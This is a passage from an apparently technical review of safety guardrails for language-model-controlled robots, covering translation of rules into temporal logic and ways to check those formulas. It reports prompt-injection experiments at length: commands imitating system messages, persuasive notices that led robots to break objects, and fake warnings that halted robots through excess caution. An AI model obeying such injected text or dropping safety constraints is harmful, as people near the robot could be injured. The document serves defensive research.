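In Dorzhiev's experiments, whether some models obeyed an injected command depended on its form. A simulated wheeled robot read a label on an object and moved to one of two zones. Dorzhiev tested five models on three injected commands, running each command 100 times per model. Two models always resisted a plain order to disregard earlier instructions, but always obeyed text that imitated a system message or the markers in a model's prompt. Two others, including the smallest model tested, obeyed all three commands every time. However, the robot was designed to take its destination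 from the label, so the injected commands appeared where the model was supposed to look for instructions.

RIPA also includes a clear case of false facts. Dorzhiev faked the readings of the robot's laser distance sensor, which software turns into a short text describing obstacles in eight directions. The robot turned when the text described an obstacle in front, and stopped when it described obstacles everywhere. These attacks succeeded in all 60 runs, but the model's responses were sensible given the text. In another 30 runs, the robot stopped even though the text described a clear path ahead and obstacles only in the other seven directions, so the model also responded badly to the text it received. Someone able to fake these readings could also have sent the robot movement commands directly, so the experiment is mainly useful for testing whether the model accepts false sensor readings.

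### Text without a competing task

A planner can compare a suspicious note with its assigned task. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi tested this in *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), using a simulated kitchen where GPT-4o-mini controlled one or more robots. They tried to make the robots break a mug and an egg, either by changing the task or by adding text to what a robot observed.

A plain command led a single robot to complete on average 20% of the harmful actions when given as an observation, and 50% when given as part of the task. The average was 70% when the observation was instead a notice that gave a plausible reason for breaking the objects, or a list of commands in the robot's own format. Observations were much less effective when the goal took four dependent steps. The average for the three kinds of text tested on both goals fell from 63% to 15%.

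The text also affected a robot that hadn't observed it. When the researchers put the text in the first robot's observations, the second robot took part in the damage in all five runs. When they put it in the second robot's observations, the first robot never took part. The model read both robots' observations in one prompt and wrote the first robot's action before the second's. Each condition had only five runs, and five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 48%.

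Sending the model a separate request for each robot stopped the second robot from joining in. The researchers then tried 12 ways around this separation. Eleven failed to produce a harmful action, even when the harmful goal reached the second robot's list of subtasks, because the robot kept to its assigned task. The twelfth presented the damage as a way to protect the food the robot was carrying, and in one of five runs the robot finished its task and then broke the egg.

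RoboGuard's translator also processes the whole map at once, so a note attached to a bench could change the constraints on a sidewalk. A tester should therefore check the whole formula for changes, not only the constraints on the object with the note.

Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, overlaid harmful instructions on images of simulated rooms and gave the model no competing request from a user. In tests with 3,957 harmful goals, the attack's success rate ranged from 21% for Claude 3.5 to 75% for Qwen3-VL, with GPT-4o at 59%. Qwen3-VL followed unmodified harmful instructions 29% of the time when it received them directly and 57% of the time when they appeared in the scene. Two existing defenses lowered the 75% success rate only to 52% and 65%.

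These models are older than the current generation, and the researchers used software to search for persuasive wording, so the percentages are weak evidence of how an ordinary sign would affect a current model. The difference between 29% and 57% is more informative because it suggests that the model was less cautious about harmful text in the scene than about the same text in a direct request.

### False alarms and excess caution

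An attacker may prefer to stop a robot. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) added short warnings to the speech transcript of a simulated home robot. The warnings used ordinary safety language, such as a command to stop or a report of an overheating motor. With the more effective phrases, one warning stopped the robot in 38% to 74% of trials, depending on which of four models controlled it. Three different warnings stopped it in 79% to 98%. Repeating the same warning was less effective than using different ones, perhaps because the models treated different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency.

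Warnings that the models could check against the camera image usually stopped the robot less often than warnings they couldn't check. Averaged over all the tests, a report of spilled liquid stopped the robot 2.4% of the time and a report of an overheating motor 10.9%. A translator that receives only the scene graph has no image to check, so a false record of a spill might influence it more.

False alarms would probably make a translator add prohibitions. The guarantee would still hold, but the prohibitions could keep the robot out of places where it has to work. A few false hazards on different objects could have a larger effect than one if the translator also treats them as independent evidence.

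Telling the model to distrust such warnings can reduce stops, but it can also make the model miss genuine hazards. Steinberg and Gal tried seven sets of instructions, one of which treated the audio as trustworthy. The set that called for the most suspicion lowered the average rate of stops from 67.6% to 11.7%, but all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Qwen3-VL-32B also kept pausing to acknowledge the warnings, so the attack still disrupted 98% of its trials.

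Hiding text from the model has a similar drawback. Samarakoon and colleagues covered all visible writing in the image before giving it to the model, and none of 5,400 attack trials succeeded. But a translator protected this way would also miss a real sign about wet paint or high voltage.

### Would the same attacks work on a translator?

There are good reasons to expect lower success rates against a translator, which has a narrow task and a fixed output format. It writes formulas about named objects and functions, so an order to break a mug has no obvious place in its answer. It also translates the safety rules one at a time, and each rule may keep it focused, as the assigned task did for the robots in the kitchen. The four-step goal was hard to achieve through observations, so an attacker might also struggle to make a translator write a particular complex formula.

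However, the fixed format does little to prevent omissions. A formula without the ban on `sidewalk_2` is still valid, and the attacker doesn't have to make the model write anything new. A dropped constraint is therefore more likely than a reversed one.

The task itself may also make a translator easier to mislead. The translator is supposed to use the scene to interpret a general rule, so it can't treat descriptions as irrelevant. It has no user goal against which a strange record would stand out. RoboGuard's developers also tell their translator not to be too conservative, and a note that gives a reason to relax a rule is consistent with that instruction.

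The planner studies therefore can't provide a success rate for translators. But they show that several models follow text in a scene even when it conflicts with their task, so it is risky to call a translator shielded from such text without testing it.

### An experiment on the translator itself

A direct test would be fairly cheap because it needs no robot, planner or simulator. A team would collect saved scene graphs from the places where the robot will work, and experts would write a reference formula, φ*, for each. The translator would then receive three versions of every graph:

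- **Clean:** the original map.
- **Control:** the map with harmless text added.
- **Altered:** the map with the attack text in the same field, matched to the control text in length and style.

The test needs a control version because extra text can change a model's behavior even when it contains no attack. In the ProgPrompt tests by Liu, Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek completed 45% of its tasks in the clean condition but 18% with harmless text matched to the command-like attack. With Qwen-3.6-Plus, harmless text matched to the false records raised completion from 30% to 51%. A researcher who compared only clean and altered graphs could mistake such effects for the result of an attack.

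In the main test, the attack text should act as an instruction without changing any fact about the scene, so that φ* stays the same for all three versions. False facts need a separate test with two reference formulas, one for the real scene and one for the scene as the map describes it. If the generated formula implies the second but not the first, the translator handled the false information correctly. Borderline records, such as a note that someone has approved an area, should form their own group. Experts would have to decide beforehand which sources are allowed to relax a rule.

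The main measurement is how often the new formula still implies φ* for finite plans. The program that tests this should also check the reverse, to detect extra restrictions, and whether any plan satisfies the new formula at all. For the parking lot, where φ* = G¬goto(sidewalk_2) ∧ G¬inspect(person_1), the results could look like this:

| Effect of the text | Generated formula | Implies φ*? | Does φ* imply it? |
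|---|---|---|---|
| None | G¬goto(sidewalk_2) ∧ G¬inspect(person_1) | Yes | Yes |
| Constraint dropped | G¬inspect(person_1) | No | Yes |
| Constraint reversed | F goto(sidewalk_2) ∧ G¬inspect(person_1) | No | No |
| Constraint added | G¬goto(sidewalk_2) ∧ G¬inspect(person_1) ∧ G¬goto(sidewalk_1) | Yes | No |
| Contradiction added | G¬goto(sidewalk_2) ∧ G¬inspect(person_1) ∧ F goto(sidewalk_2) | Yes, but no plan satisfies it | No |

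The team should compare the control and altered versions scene by scene. Suppose that in 12 scenes only the control graph's formula implies φ*, and in 2 scenes only the altered graph's formula does. If the attack text made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. If the attack text never breaks a formula in 100 independent scenes, the true rate of broken formulas could still be as high as 3.6%.

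The team should also report how many clean graphs produced a formula that failed to imply φ*. Excluding these graphs, as the ESTI study excludes failed tasks, isolates the effect of the attack but hides the translator's ordinary mistakes.

Each graph needs several runs because a model's output can vary even at its least random setting. In Dorzhiev's tests, one attack on DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in all five runs of a small sample, but in only 61% of 100 runs. But repeating one text can't show how the translator would respond to another, so most of the effort should go into varying the scenes, wordings and map fields. The wordings should include plain commands, claims of authority, apparent changes to a safety rule and text in the style of the map's records.

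If some texts change the formula, the team can print them, place them in front of the robot and let its software build the map. Many would probably never reach the translator, because the camera might miss them or the image-reading model might leave them out of its description. The share that reach it would indicate how much of the risk comes from a passerby with a printed sign and how much requires access to the robot's data.

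## Checking each formula before the robot obeys it

Translators also write wrong formulas when nobody is attacking them, and most of those formulas are valid LTL that the checker loads without an error. The translator finishes before the robot moves, so software or a person can examine each formula first.

### How often the meaning is wrong

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safety rules for language-model agents. In the studies of linear temporal logic (LTL), leading models wrote syntactically valid formulas more than 90% of the time. Output with the correct meaning was much rarer, although the clearest figures come from one benchmark for PDDL, which is a language for describing planning problems rather than a temporal logic. GPT-4o's PDDL was valid in 96.1% of cases but described the intended problem in only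 24.8%. The best fine-tuned model described the intended problem in 34.2%. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the 24.8% and 34.2% figures as very low, partly because they come from a single benchmark.

A test on LTL found a similar gap. For *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft control systems and asked GPT-4o to translate them into LTL without giving it any examples. It wrote 100 valid formulas, of which 49 were correct. The model identified 98.5% of the atomic propositions, so its mistakes were mostly in how it combined them.

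One of the requirements concerns a navigation system with two inertial modules. While the system uses both, the attitude angle must be a weighted average of their readings, unless the system switches to one module or regains its GPS signal. With shortened names, GPT-4o wrote:

G((dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps) → average)

The experts' reference formula was:

G(dual → (average U (single ∨ gps)))

GPT-4o translated "unless" as plain negation, so its formula requires the average only while the system is using both modules and neither exception applies. Under the reference formula, once the system uses both modules, it must use the average until one of the exceptions occurs. If the system briefly stopped using the two modules together without either exception occurring, GPT-4o's formula would allow any angle during that time, but the reference formula would still require the average.

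The reference formula may also be wrong. It uses U, which requires one of the exceptions to occur eventually, but no controller can guarantee that a GPS signal will return. The weaker operator W would fit the English better.

Many benchmarks test only whether a system gets the logic right, not whether it matches the actions in a sentence to the robot's own names for them. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that scores the two separately. When placeholders such as "prop_1" stood in for the actions, the best system translated every sentence correctly. When it also had to find the actions and match them to the robot's names, its accuracy fell to between 46.2% and 60.1%, depending on the setting. In one warehouse sentence, it had to recognize that dropping off "the long chair" meant `deliver(bench, loading_dock)`.

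RoboGuard's translator gets the names from the map, which makes matching them easier. But it also has to identify which objects are dangerous, which this benchmark doesn't test.

Error rates also depend on how well a model knows a test's conventions. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 twenty examples from a benchmark for Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a logic related to LTL with time intervals. GPT-5.2 got 48% of the translations wrong. T5, a much smaller and older model that other researchers had trained on the benchmark, got about 2% wrong. The benchmark also pairs 114 sentences with conflicting reference formulas, so some of the translations counted as GPT-5.2's errors are probably reasonable readings. A designer has to measure the error rate on maps from the robot's own workplace rather than take it from the literature.

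### Checks that need no language model

The easiest check is to parse the formula. If parsing fails, the software should reject the whole formula, not just drop the malformed part. In the spacecraft test, a parser would have caught 12 of GPT-4o's 63 wrong formulas.

The software can then look up each proposition in a list built from the robot's functions and the current map. This catches a ban on `sidewalk_3` when the map has only two sidewalks. In *GinSign*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) prevent such errors by having a small model choose from the list instead of writing names freely. The model first picks a function, then arguments of the type that function accepts. They report that 95.5% of the resulting formulas were logically equivalent to the reference. A lookup can't catch a formula that names the wrong sidewalk if that sidewalk exists.

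A program can also write the formulas instead of the language model. In Ma and colleagues' system, GPT-4o breaks a requirement into a tree of conditions, time expressions and basic facts. A program checks that each part of the tree is well formed, then converts the tree into LTL by fixed rules. All 112 formulas were valid and 99 were correct. Without the check, 95 were correct, and without the tree, 73 were, so most of the improvement came from the tree.

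The next tests look for formulas that are valid but useless:

- **Contradiction:** does any plan satisfy φ_safe?
- **Emptiness:** does any plan break this constraint? If not, the constraint forbids nothing.
- **Hidden obligation:** can the robot comply by staying where it is? If not, the translator has required an action.

The emptiness test works only if it includes the condition that each step of a plan contains exactly one call. Otherwise it would miss faulty constraints such as the earlier knife rule, G(grab(knife) → ¬touch(person)), which no plan can break.

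Testing constraints for emptiness one at a time takes less computation, because automata for long formulas can be large. The formulas for Wu and colleagues' drone tasks produced automata averaging 354 states and more than 21,000 transitions. But the contradiction test has to cover the whole formula, since two constraints can each be reasonable and still conflict.

None of these tests can find a missing ban, because the rest of the formula still passes them all.

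### Sample plans

A designer can find missing bans by running the checker on plans whose correct result is known. The benchmark by English and colleagues supplies two such plans for every formula, one that should pass and one that should fail. In the warehouse setting, 71.4% of the best system's formulas accepted the plan that should pass and 74.8% rejected the one that should fail, but only 46.2% did both. Testing only with acceptable plans would miss many errors, since a formula that forbids nothing accepts every plan.

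Four plans would cover most of the errors in the parking-lot example:

| Sample plan | Correct result | Error that a wrong result would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| goto(sidewalk_1), then inspect(bench_1) | Pass | An unnecessary ban, or a ban on the wrong sidewalk |
| goto(sidewalk_2) | Fail | A missing or reversed ban |
| goto(sidewalk_1), then goto(sidewalk_2) | Fail | A ban without G, which covers only the first step |
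| inspect(road_sign_1) | Fail | A ban that leaves out another way to reach the person |

This method works well on saved maps, for instance when the model has changed. On a new map, nobody has written down the correct results. A program could generate some of them, for example that any plan to visit a region with a person in it must fail. But a designer who can write that test can also add the ban directly to φ_safe, where the translator can't leave it out.

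### Translating the formula back into English

Back-translation can reveal errors on a map nobody has seen before. A language model receives only the formula and writes out its meaning, and a person or another model compares the result with the original text. The reversed oven constraint from the household tests, G¬switchoff(oven), would translate back to "never switch the oven off," which is an obvious mistake in a fire-safety rule.

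The comparison has to detect differences in meaning. *VeriTrans* (Liu, Srivastva and colleagues, 2026) translates puzzles into propositional logic, which has no operators for time, and compares the original and back-translated texts by their weighted word counts. This method ignores word order, so it would treat "visit A before B" and "visit B before A" as identical.

Their system accepts a formula if the similarity is at least 75%. It accepted formulas for 67.7% of 2,100 puzzles, and 94.2% of those formulas led to the right answer about whether the puzzle's conditions could all hold at once. Without the filter, 94.46% did, so by this measure rejecting about a third of the formulas did not improve accuracy.

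But the similarity score did track whether the formula itself was right. Formulas were equivalent to the reference in 98.3% of cases with similarity of 90% or more, and in 54.1% of cases below 70%. A wrong formula can still give the right yes-or-no answer to a puzzle, but equivalence matters more for a guardrail because a hostile user will look for a plan on which the two formulas give different answers.

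RoboGuard's rules are too general to compare directly with a back-translated formula. "Do not harm anyone" and "never go to `sidewalk_2`" are worded very differently, even when the second correctly applies the first. However, RoboGuard's translator also gives a reason for each constraint, and the software could compare the back-translation with that reason. In the published doorway example, the reason was that the robot must leave immediately. The formula would translate back to "after entering the doorway, the robot must eventually do something else," and a careful reader or model would detect the difference in timing. This comparison can't show whether the reason was sound.

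### Voting over repeated translations

A translator that makes random mistakes rarely makes the same one every time. In SELP, Wu and colleagues have a model paraphrase the user's command in 20 ways and write ten formulas for each paraphrase. The Spot library groups the logically equivalent formulas, and the system uses one from the largest group. This voting raised accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% on drone tasks and from 87.4% to 95.2% on tasks in which a robot arm moved blocks.

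Wu and colleagues point out that the method needs a model that is right more than half the time. This must hold for each command, not just on average. If each of 200 independent formulas had an 88.4% chance of being correct, the vote would almost never fail. But it failed on 2% of the drone tasks, so the model must usually get some commands wrong, and more votes won't fix those.

Wang and colleagues measured the same problem with GPT-5.2 on STL. They found that 77.8% of translations were wrong when repeated attempts disagreed, and 37.5% were wrong even when they agreed. It therefore makes sense to reject a formula when its translations disagree, but agreement is only weak evidence that the formula is correct.

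RoboGuard's translator would also split the vote for harmless reasons. One run might ban inspecting the bench and another might not, which makes the two formulas logically different even though both protect the person. For prohibitions, the software could instead keep every ban that appears in any run. If each run missed a given ban 10% of the time, independently of the others, all five runs would miss it once in 100,000 cases. The robot would accumulate unnecessary bans, though, and real misses are unlikely to be independent. If the model fails to recognize in one run that a can of compressed air is dangerous on a burner, it will probably fail in the other four too.

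### Human review

A human reviewer can use knowledge that is in neither the rules nor the map, but review is slow. Ma and colleagues strongly recommend human review for safety-critical requirements, and their system draws the tree as a diagram so engineers can follow it without reading LTL. They turned off human review in their tests, so they didn't measure how many errors reviewers would catch.

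Careful review can take a lot of work. To produce the reference formulas, two annotators from a team of five experts independently translated each requirement. The experts then discussed every disagreement, and a senior engineer reviewed the final formulas. A single reviewer is less reliable, since even specialists often get LTL wrong.

A reviewer who reads φ_safe sees only what the translator included. To find omissions, they also need a list of the places and objects that the formula leaves unrestricted. In the parking lot example, if the formula failed to restrict `sidewalk_2`, the list would include it with a note that `person_1` is there. A conventional program can make the list and describe simple bans in fixed English phrases, so the reviewer doesn't depend on another language model.

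No one can review the formulas by hand every time a moving robot updates its map. An operator could have people review the formulas for saved maps before deployment, and after that review only the formulas that the automatic checks reject.

### Accepting only the formulas with good scores

Back-translation and repeated sampling score how suspicious a formula is, so someone has to choose the score at which the software rejects it. Wang and colleagues set this threshold using translations that a program has already marked right or wrong by comparing them with reference formulas. Their method, SCP-NL2TL, needs only the original sentence and the translator's output, so it works with any translator.

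The first score comes from back-translation. GPT-5.2 turns the formula into English, and GPT-5.4 rates how well this matches the original sentence. It gives four ratings from 0 to 100, for logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. If A is their average, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the score is:

S_bt = 1 − A

In one example, a time window was supposed to start whenever a condition became true, but the formula started it at the beginning of the plan. The formula's ratings were 95, 70, 40 and 68, which gives a score of about 0.32. A formula that doesn't parse gets the worst score, 1.

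The second score measures disagreement. The translator writes k formulas for the same sentence, and software groups the equivalent ones. If the largest group has m members, the score is:

S_sc = 1 − m/k

Wang and colleagues use five formulas, so this score is 0 if all five agree and 0.4 if only three do. The final score S is the average of this score and the other one. If three of the five formulas had agreed in the time-window example, S would have been about 0.36.

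The software accepts a formula if S is no higher than a threshold τ. To choose τ, the operator needs n calibration cases, each with a score and a verdict of right or wrong. Let N(τ) be the number of wrong formulas among them that score τ or lower. The operator picks a risk budget α and uses the largest threshold for which

(N(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the new formula is wrong too.

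Suppose there are 199 calibration cases and the budget is 5%. The number of wrong formulas accepted, N, must then satisfy (N + 1)/200 ≤ 0.05, so N can be at most nine. The operator sorts the cases by score and raises the threshold as far as possible without accepting a tenth wrong formula. If 120 of the 199 formulas score at or below that threshold, the software would accept 111 correct formulas and nine wrong ones, and reject the other 79.

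### What the theorem promises

Theorem 1 in *SCP-NL2TL* gives an upper bound of α on the joint risk, the probability that a new formula is both wrong and accepted. The bound holds if the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probabilities. In practice, the new case has to come from the same kind of source as the calibration cases.

The proof uses the same numbers. The new case and the 199 calibration cases make 200, and each is equally likely to have been the new one. Whichever case is new, the other 199 set a threshold that admits at most nine of their wrong formulas. If the new case's formula is wrong and the software still accepts it, that formula must be among the ten lowest-scoring wrong formulas in all 200 cases. At most ten cases can meet that description, so the probability that the new formula is wrong and accepted is at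 most 10/200, or 5%.

The proof requires only that each case be labeled right or wrong. The designer of a RoboGuard-style system could therefore treat a formula as wrong only when it fails to imply the intended formula, φ*, so that overcautious formulas don't count against the risk budget. Each calibration case would be a saved map with a formula written by experts.

The promised limit α is a share of all formulas, not just the accepted ones, so the error rate among accepted formulas can be higher than α. In the example, 9 of the 120 accepted formulas (7.5%) are wrong. If the software accepted only a quarter of all formulas, a joint risk of 5% would mean that one in five accepted formulas was wrong.

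The bound also holds only on average over the calibration sets an operator might have collected. With 199 independent cases and a 5% budget, the true joint risk for one particular set could easily lie anywhere from about 2.4% to 8.4%. The bound applies to each formula separately, so a robot that needs 20 new formulas per mission could receive one wrong formula per mission on average without exceeding the budget.

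Small budgets need many cases. A 1% budget requires at least 99, and then the threshold can't admit a single wrong formula.

### How well it worked

Wang and colleagues grouped their LTL sentences by number of atomic propositions and calibrated each group on 200 examples. The table shows the share of all sentences that led to a wrong formula being accepted, averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

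| Propositions in the formula | Accept everything | 5% budget | 10% budget | 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | 64.9% | Accepts nothing | Accepts nothing | 18.6% |
| Three | 50.3% | Accepts nothing | 7.7% | 19.0% |
| Four or more | 50.3% | 4.8% | 9.8% | 19.8% |

The method stayed within its budget in every row, but in three cases it did so only by rejecting every formula. This happens when too many wrong formulas share the lowest score, because any threshold that admits one of them admits them all. The disagreement score has this problem when used alone, since five samples can produce only five different values.

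The shortest formulas were the hardest to judge. Nearly all their errors were wrong operators or misplaced parentheses, and a formula with either mistake can still sound plausible in English. Overall, a wrong LTL formula scored worse than a correct one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

With such a weak score, the software has to reject most of the translator's output to stay within the budget. On STL, with all difficulty levels calibrated together, the software accepted only 34.7% of formulas at a 10% budget, and more than a quarter of those could be wrong without exceeding it. The method did much better on SpaTiaL, a logic for spatial relations, where a fine-tuned translator made errors about 15% of the time. There, the score ranked a wrong formula as worse than a correct one 92% of the time, and the software accepted 88.9% of formulas at the same budget. Selective acceptance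 is therefore most useful when the translator is already fairly good.

### ConformalNL2LTL

ConformalNL2LTL also uses calibration data, but applies them while the translator builds the formula. English and colleagues describe it as a series of questions, each settling one part of the formula. If the model is confident enough about an answer, the system keeps it. Otherwise, according to Wang and colleagues, the system passes the question to a stronger model or the user.

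ConformalNL2LTL aims to guarantee a minimum rate of correct translations, whereas SCP-NL2TL limits the rate of accepted mistakes and may return no formula. ConformalNL2LTL keeps the robot working as long as someone is available to answer questions. However, it has to control how the translator writes the formula, while SCP-NL2TL can check the finished output of any model.

ConformalNL2LTL translates the user's own instruction, so the user is the right person to ask what it means. RoboGuard's constraints are supposed to hold against a hostile user, who could answer that the sidewalk is safe. Questions about those constraints would have to go to the operator or another person the designer trusts.

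### How the checks hold up against an attacker

Dantas and colleagues warn that attackers can also target verification components, and they found no adversarial tests of a complete pipeline from written rules to enforcement. The experiments on SELP's voting, VeriTrans and SCP-NL2TL didn't include an attacker either, but how these methods work gives a fair idea of what would happen if someone placed text on the robot's map.

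The statistical bound assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, so it would no longer apply if an attacker chose a map that doesn't resemble them. Ordinary changes can also break the bound. When Wang and colleagues calibrated the threshold on the most complex STL sentences and used it on moderately complex ones, the joint risk was 15.1%, above the 10% budget.

SCP-NL2TL has a filter for unfamiliar input that converts each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measures the distance to the nearest sentences in a reference set. With 50 calibration sentences and a 5% limit, it rejects a new sentence if at most one of the 50 is at least as far from the reference set. The filter made no difference in the case with the 15.1% risk. An attacker could make detection even harder by copying the style of ordinary map records, as the false records in the planner attacks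 did. One altered description among hundreds of genuine ones would barely change the numbers for the map as a whole.

The operator could add attacked maps to the calibration set. The bound would then hold for a similar mix of attacks, but not for an attacker who studies the system and tries something else.

**Voting can strengthen an attack.** All the samples come from the same map, so they contain the same hostile text. If that text makes the translator drop a particular ban in 80% of runs, and the runs are otherwise independent, a majority of five would drop it 94% of the time. If the text works in 30% of runs, voting lowers its success rate to 16%. In Dorzhiev's tests with a simulated robot, some models obeyed an injected command in all 100 runs. A translator that did the same would produce perfect agreement and the best possible disagreement score.

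Varying the input would make repeated translation more useful. The software could run the translator once on the full map and once on a copy without free-text descriptions. If a ban appears only in the second formula, something in the descriptions has caused the translator to drop it. The software could keep the ban until a trusted person has reviewed the descriptions. This wouldn't catch a false label, such as `statue_1` for a person, because both copies would contain it.

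**Back-translation can miss a hazard that the formula never mentions.** Suppose hostile text makes the translator leave out the ban on `sidewalk_2`, so that only G¬inspect(person_1) remains. The back-translation is "never inspect the person," which matches the formula and is consistent with the rules on privacy and harm, since they don't mention a sidewalk. Back-translation can catch omissions when the source is a full specification, because every clause should reappear in the English. But RoboGuard's source is a general rule and the specific dangers are on the map, so comparing the English with the rule can miss the omitted ban.

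A judge model could also read the map and look for missing bans, but it would be repeating the translator's work, and the hostile text could mislead it too.

The parser, the contradiction and emptiness tests, and the sample plans don't interpret descriptions, so no wording on the map can make them accept a bad formula they would otherwise reject. Of these checks, only the sample plans can detect a missing ban, and only for hazards the designer thought of. An attacker can still use any strict check to stop the robot by adding text that makes the translations disagree until the software rejects them all.

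A team can measure these effects by running the checks on the altered maps from the translator experiment. The most useful result is the share of attacked maps that lead to a wrong formula that passes every check. If this happens with none of 72 independent attacked maps, the true rate for that kind of attack is probably below 5%.

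## Limiting the harm a bad formula can do

No check on formulas catches every omission, so a wrong φ_safe will sometimes reach the checker. A designer can limit the harm by adding protection that doesn't depend on the translator's output.

### A fixed core

One option is to have the checker enforce a second formula, φ_core, which people write and the translator can't change. The checker then accepts a plan only if it satisfies φ_core ∧ φ_safe, and

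L(φ_core ∧ φ_safe) = L(φ_core) ∩ L(φ_safe) ⊆ L(φ_core)

Every accepted plan therefore satisfies φ_core, even if an attacker dictated φ_safe word for word.

The designer can build the core from templates that a conventional program fills in from each new map. Two would cover the parking lot: never travel to a region that has a person in it, and never inspect a person. From the map, the program produces:

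φ_core = G¬at(sidewalk_2) ∧ G¬inspect(person_1)

Because at(sidewalk_2) covers every call that takes the robot there, the first ban also rules out inspecting the road sign. In the six-action version of the scene, three actions remain: driving to the parking lot, driving to the near stretch of sidewalk, and inspecting the bench. That leaves 27 of the 216 three-step plans.

The next table adds this core to the five translator errors from the earlier example. A plan counts as harmful if the robot goes to `sidewalk_2` or inspects the person.

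| Translator's error | Accepted without the core | Harmful plans among them | Accepted with the core | Harmless plans refused with the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 125 | 98 | 27 | 0 |
| Wrong object name | 64 | 56 | 8 | 19 |
| Reversed meaning | 61 | 61 | 0 | 27 |
| Wrong timing | 100 | 73 | 27 | 0 |
| Action left uncovered | 64 | 37 | 27 | 0 |

No harmful plan passes in any row. The remaining errors only make the robot less useful.

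A core can cover anything the designer can describe by type or fixed position, such as people, vehicles, labeled exits or a loading dock with known coordinates, but not hazards that depend on how an object might be used. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* reports that RoboGuard's translator tended to miss constraints that involved complex timing or subtle meaning, such as one about a hammer that could serve as a tool or a weapon. A template that banned hammers everywhere would also stop the robot from finding one for a carpenter.

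The core also depends on the map. If the map lists the person as `statue_1`, or the robot hasn't seen the person yet, the templates produce no ban. In one of RoboGuard's trials on a real robot, the map started out empty, and the guardrail had no constraints until the robot found someone.

Finally, the core should contain only rules that hold on every mission the robot will run. RoboGuard's developers also tested rules for a disaster-response robot and a construction-site robot. Only one attack got through, and the robots could still do their safe tasks. One of those tasks was to triage the people in the scene, which the ban on approaching people would have prevented.

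### When the core and the translator disagree

In the row for reversed meaning, the core forbids `sidewalk_2` and the translator's formula requires it, so no plan satisfies both. Algorithm 1 would reject every plan and return φ_safe, which in this case requires the robot to drive to the person. A system with a core therefore needs to return something else when it rejects every plan.

If the system dropped φ_safe and continued with the core alone whenever the constraints conflicted, an attacker could remove all of the translator's correct constraints by adding text to the scene that causes a contradiction.

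A safer choice is a fallback behavior that engineers have written and tested beforehand. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) calls this runtime assurance. The robot normally uses a capable but unverified controller and switches to a verified one when safety is at risk. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest a short list of emergency actions that people authorize in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or asking for help. They also warn that a crash in the checking software must never lead the robot to run the planner's raw output.

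In the parking lot, the fallback could be to stop and alert the operator. In a doorway, stopping would block the exit, so the robot would need a slow, tested way to reach a clear spot nearby.

### Restricting what the translator can write

Designers can also limit the translator's formula to prohibitions by using a simple program that accepts only formulas of the form G¬p, joined by "and." The program rejects false obligations such as F goto(sidewalk_2) and bans that lack a G. This restriction also rules out contradictions within φ_safe, because a robot can satisfy any set of such bans by staying where it is.

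A translator that can write only bans can't write conditional rules. In one outdoor scene, RoboGuard's translator wrote G(goto(road_1) → F¬goto(road_1)), which lets the robot use a road but not end its plan there. With only bans, the translator would have to keep the robot off the road entirely or let it end its plan there. The designer could restore some conditional rules by adding them to the core as templates.

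Some reversed constraints still have the permitted form. For example, G¬switchoff(oven), which kept the robot from turning off a fire hazard, is a prohibition. To exclude it, the designer could list the actions that the translator may ban and leave out switching off an oven. But the translator should still be able to ban switching off a carbon monoxide detector, so the list has to specify types of objects as well as functions, and somebody has to maintain it.

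Restricting a formula's form also can't add a missing ban. In the carbon monoxide detector case, removing the requirement to use the closet shelf wouldn't have stopped the attack, because there would still have been no ban on grabbing the detector.

SafeGate, the system that Obi and colleagues compared with RoboGuard, restricts the model further. The model identifies hazards, and the next stage matches each one to a human-written template and fills in the object names. A template can contain conditions that must always hold, conditions for a particular action, and conditions that make the robot halt. The model may overlook a hazard or choose the wrong template, but it can't write a reversed formula.

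If SafeGate finds a hazard that has no template, it withholds authorization and prompts the user to create one. A hostile user could write a weak template, so a RoboGuard-style system should send the request to the operator instead. Every hazard without a template would then delay the robot's work until the operator responded.

Forcing a model to write constraints in a valid format doesn't make them correct. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to turn laboratory safety rules into records with six fields, including the substances, the actions and the condition to check. Restricting the model's output to valid records reduced unsafe events in a simulated laboratory only from 28.7% to 26.3%. The rates had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points across four sources of rules that the model hadn't seen in training, so this small improvement is uncertain. The best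 version of the system reproduced the reference condition exactly in 23.1% of cases.

### Keeping earlier constraints

RoboGuard's translator writes new constraints as the map changes, and hostile text could cause it to drop a ban each time. Software could compare each new formula with the previous one and keep any ban missing from the new one until an operator approves its removal. This would protect the robot from text it encounters after the translator has written a good formula, but it wouldn't correct a first formula that was already wrong.

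The drawback is that bans accumulate. If a person walks through ten regions, all ten could remain closed to the robot after the person has left. Mistaken bans would also last longer, which would help an attacker who wants to stop the robot. A program could reduce the operator's work by lifting a ban once the object detector has found the region empty several times in a row, but it could then reopen an occupied region if the detector repeatedly failed to recognize the person there.

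### Replacing descriptions with typed fields

The translator is harder to influence if its map cannot contain sentences. Each object could have a class from a fixed list, a number and a position, and each region could have fields with set options, such as "dry", "wet" or "unknown" for its surface. The software would reject any other value. Chepuri and Srivastava apply a similar rule to planned actions, where the software must not replace an unknown object with the closest match.

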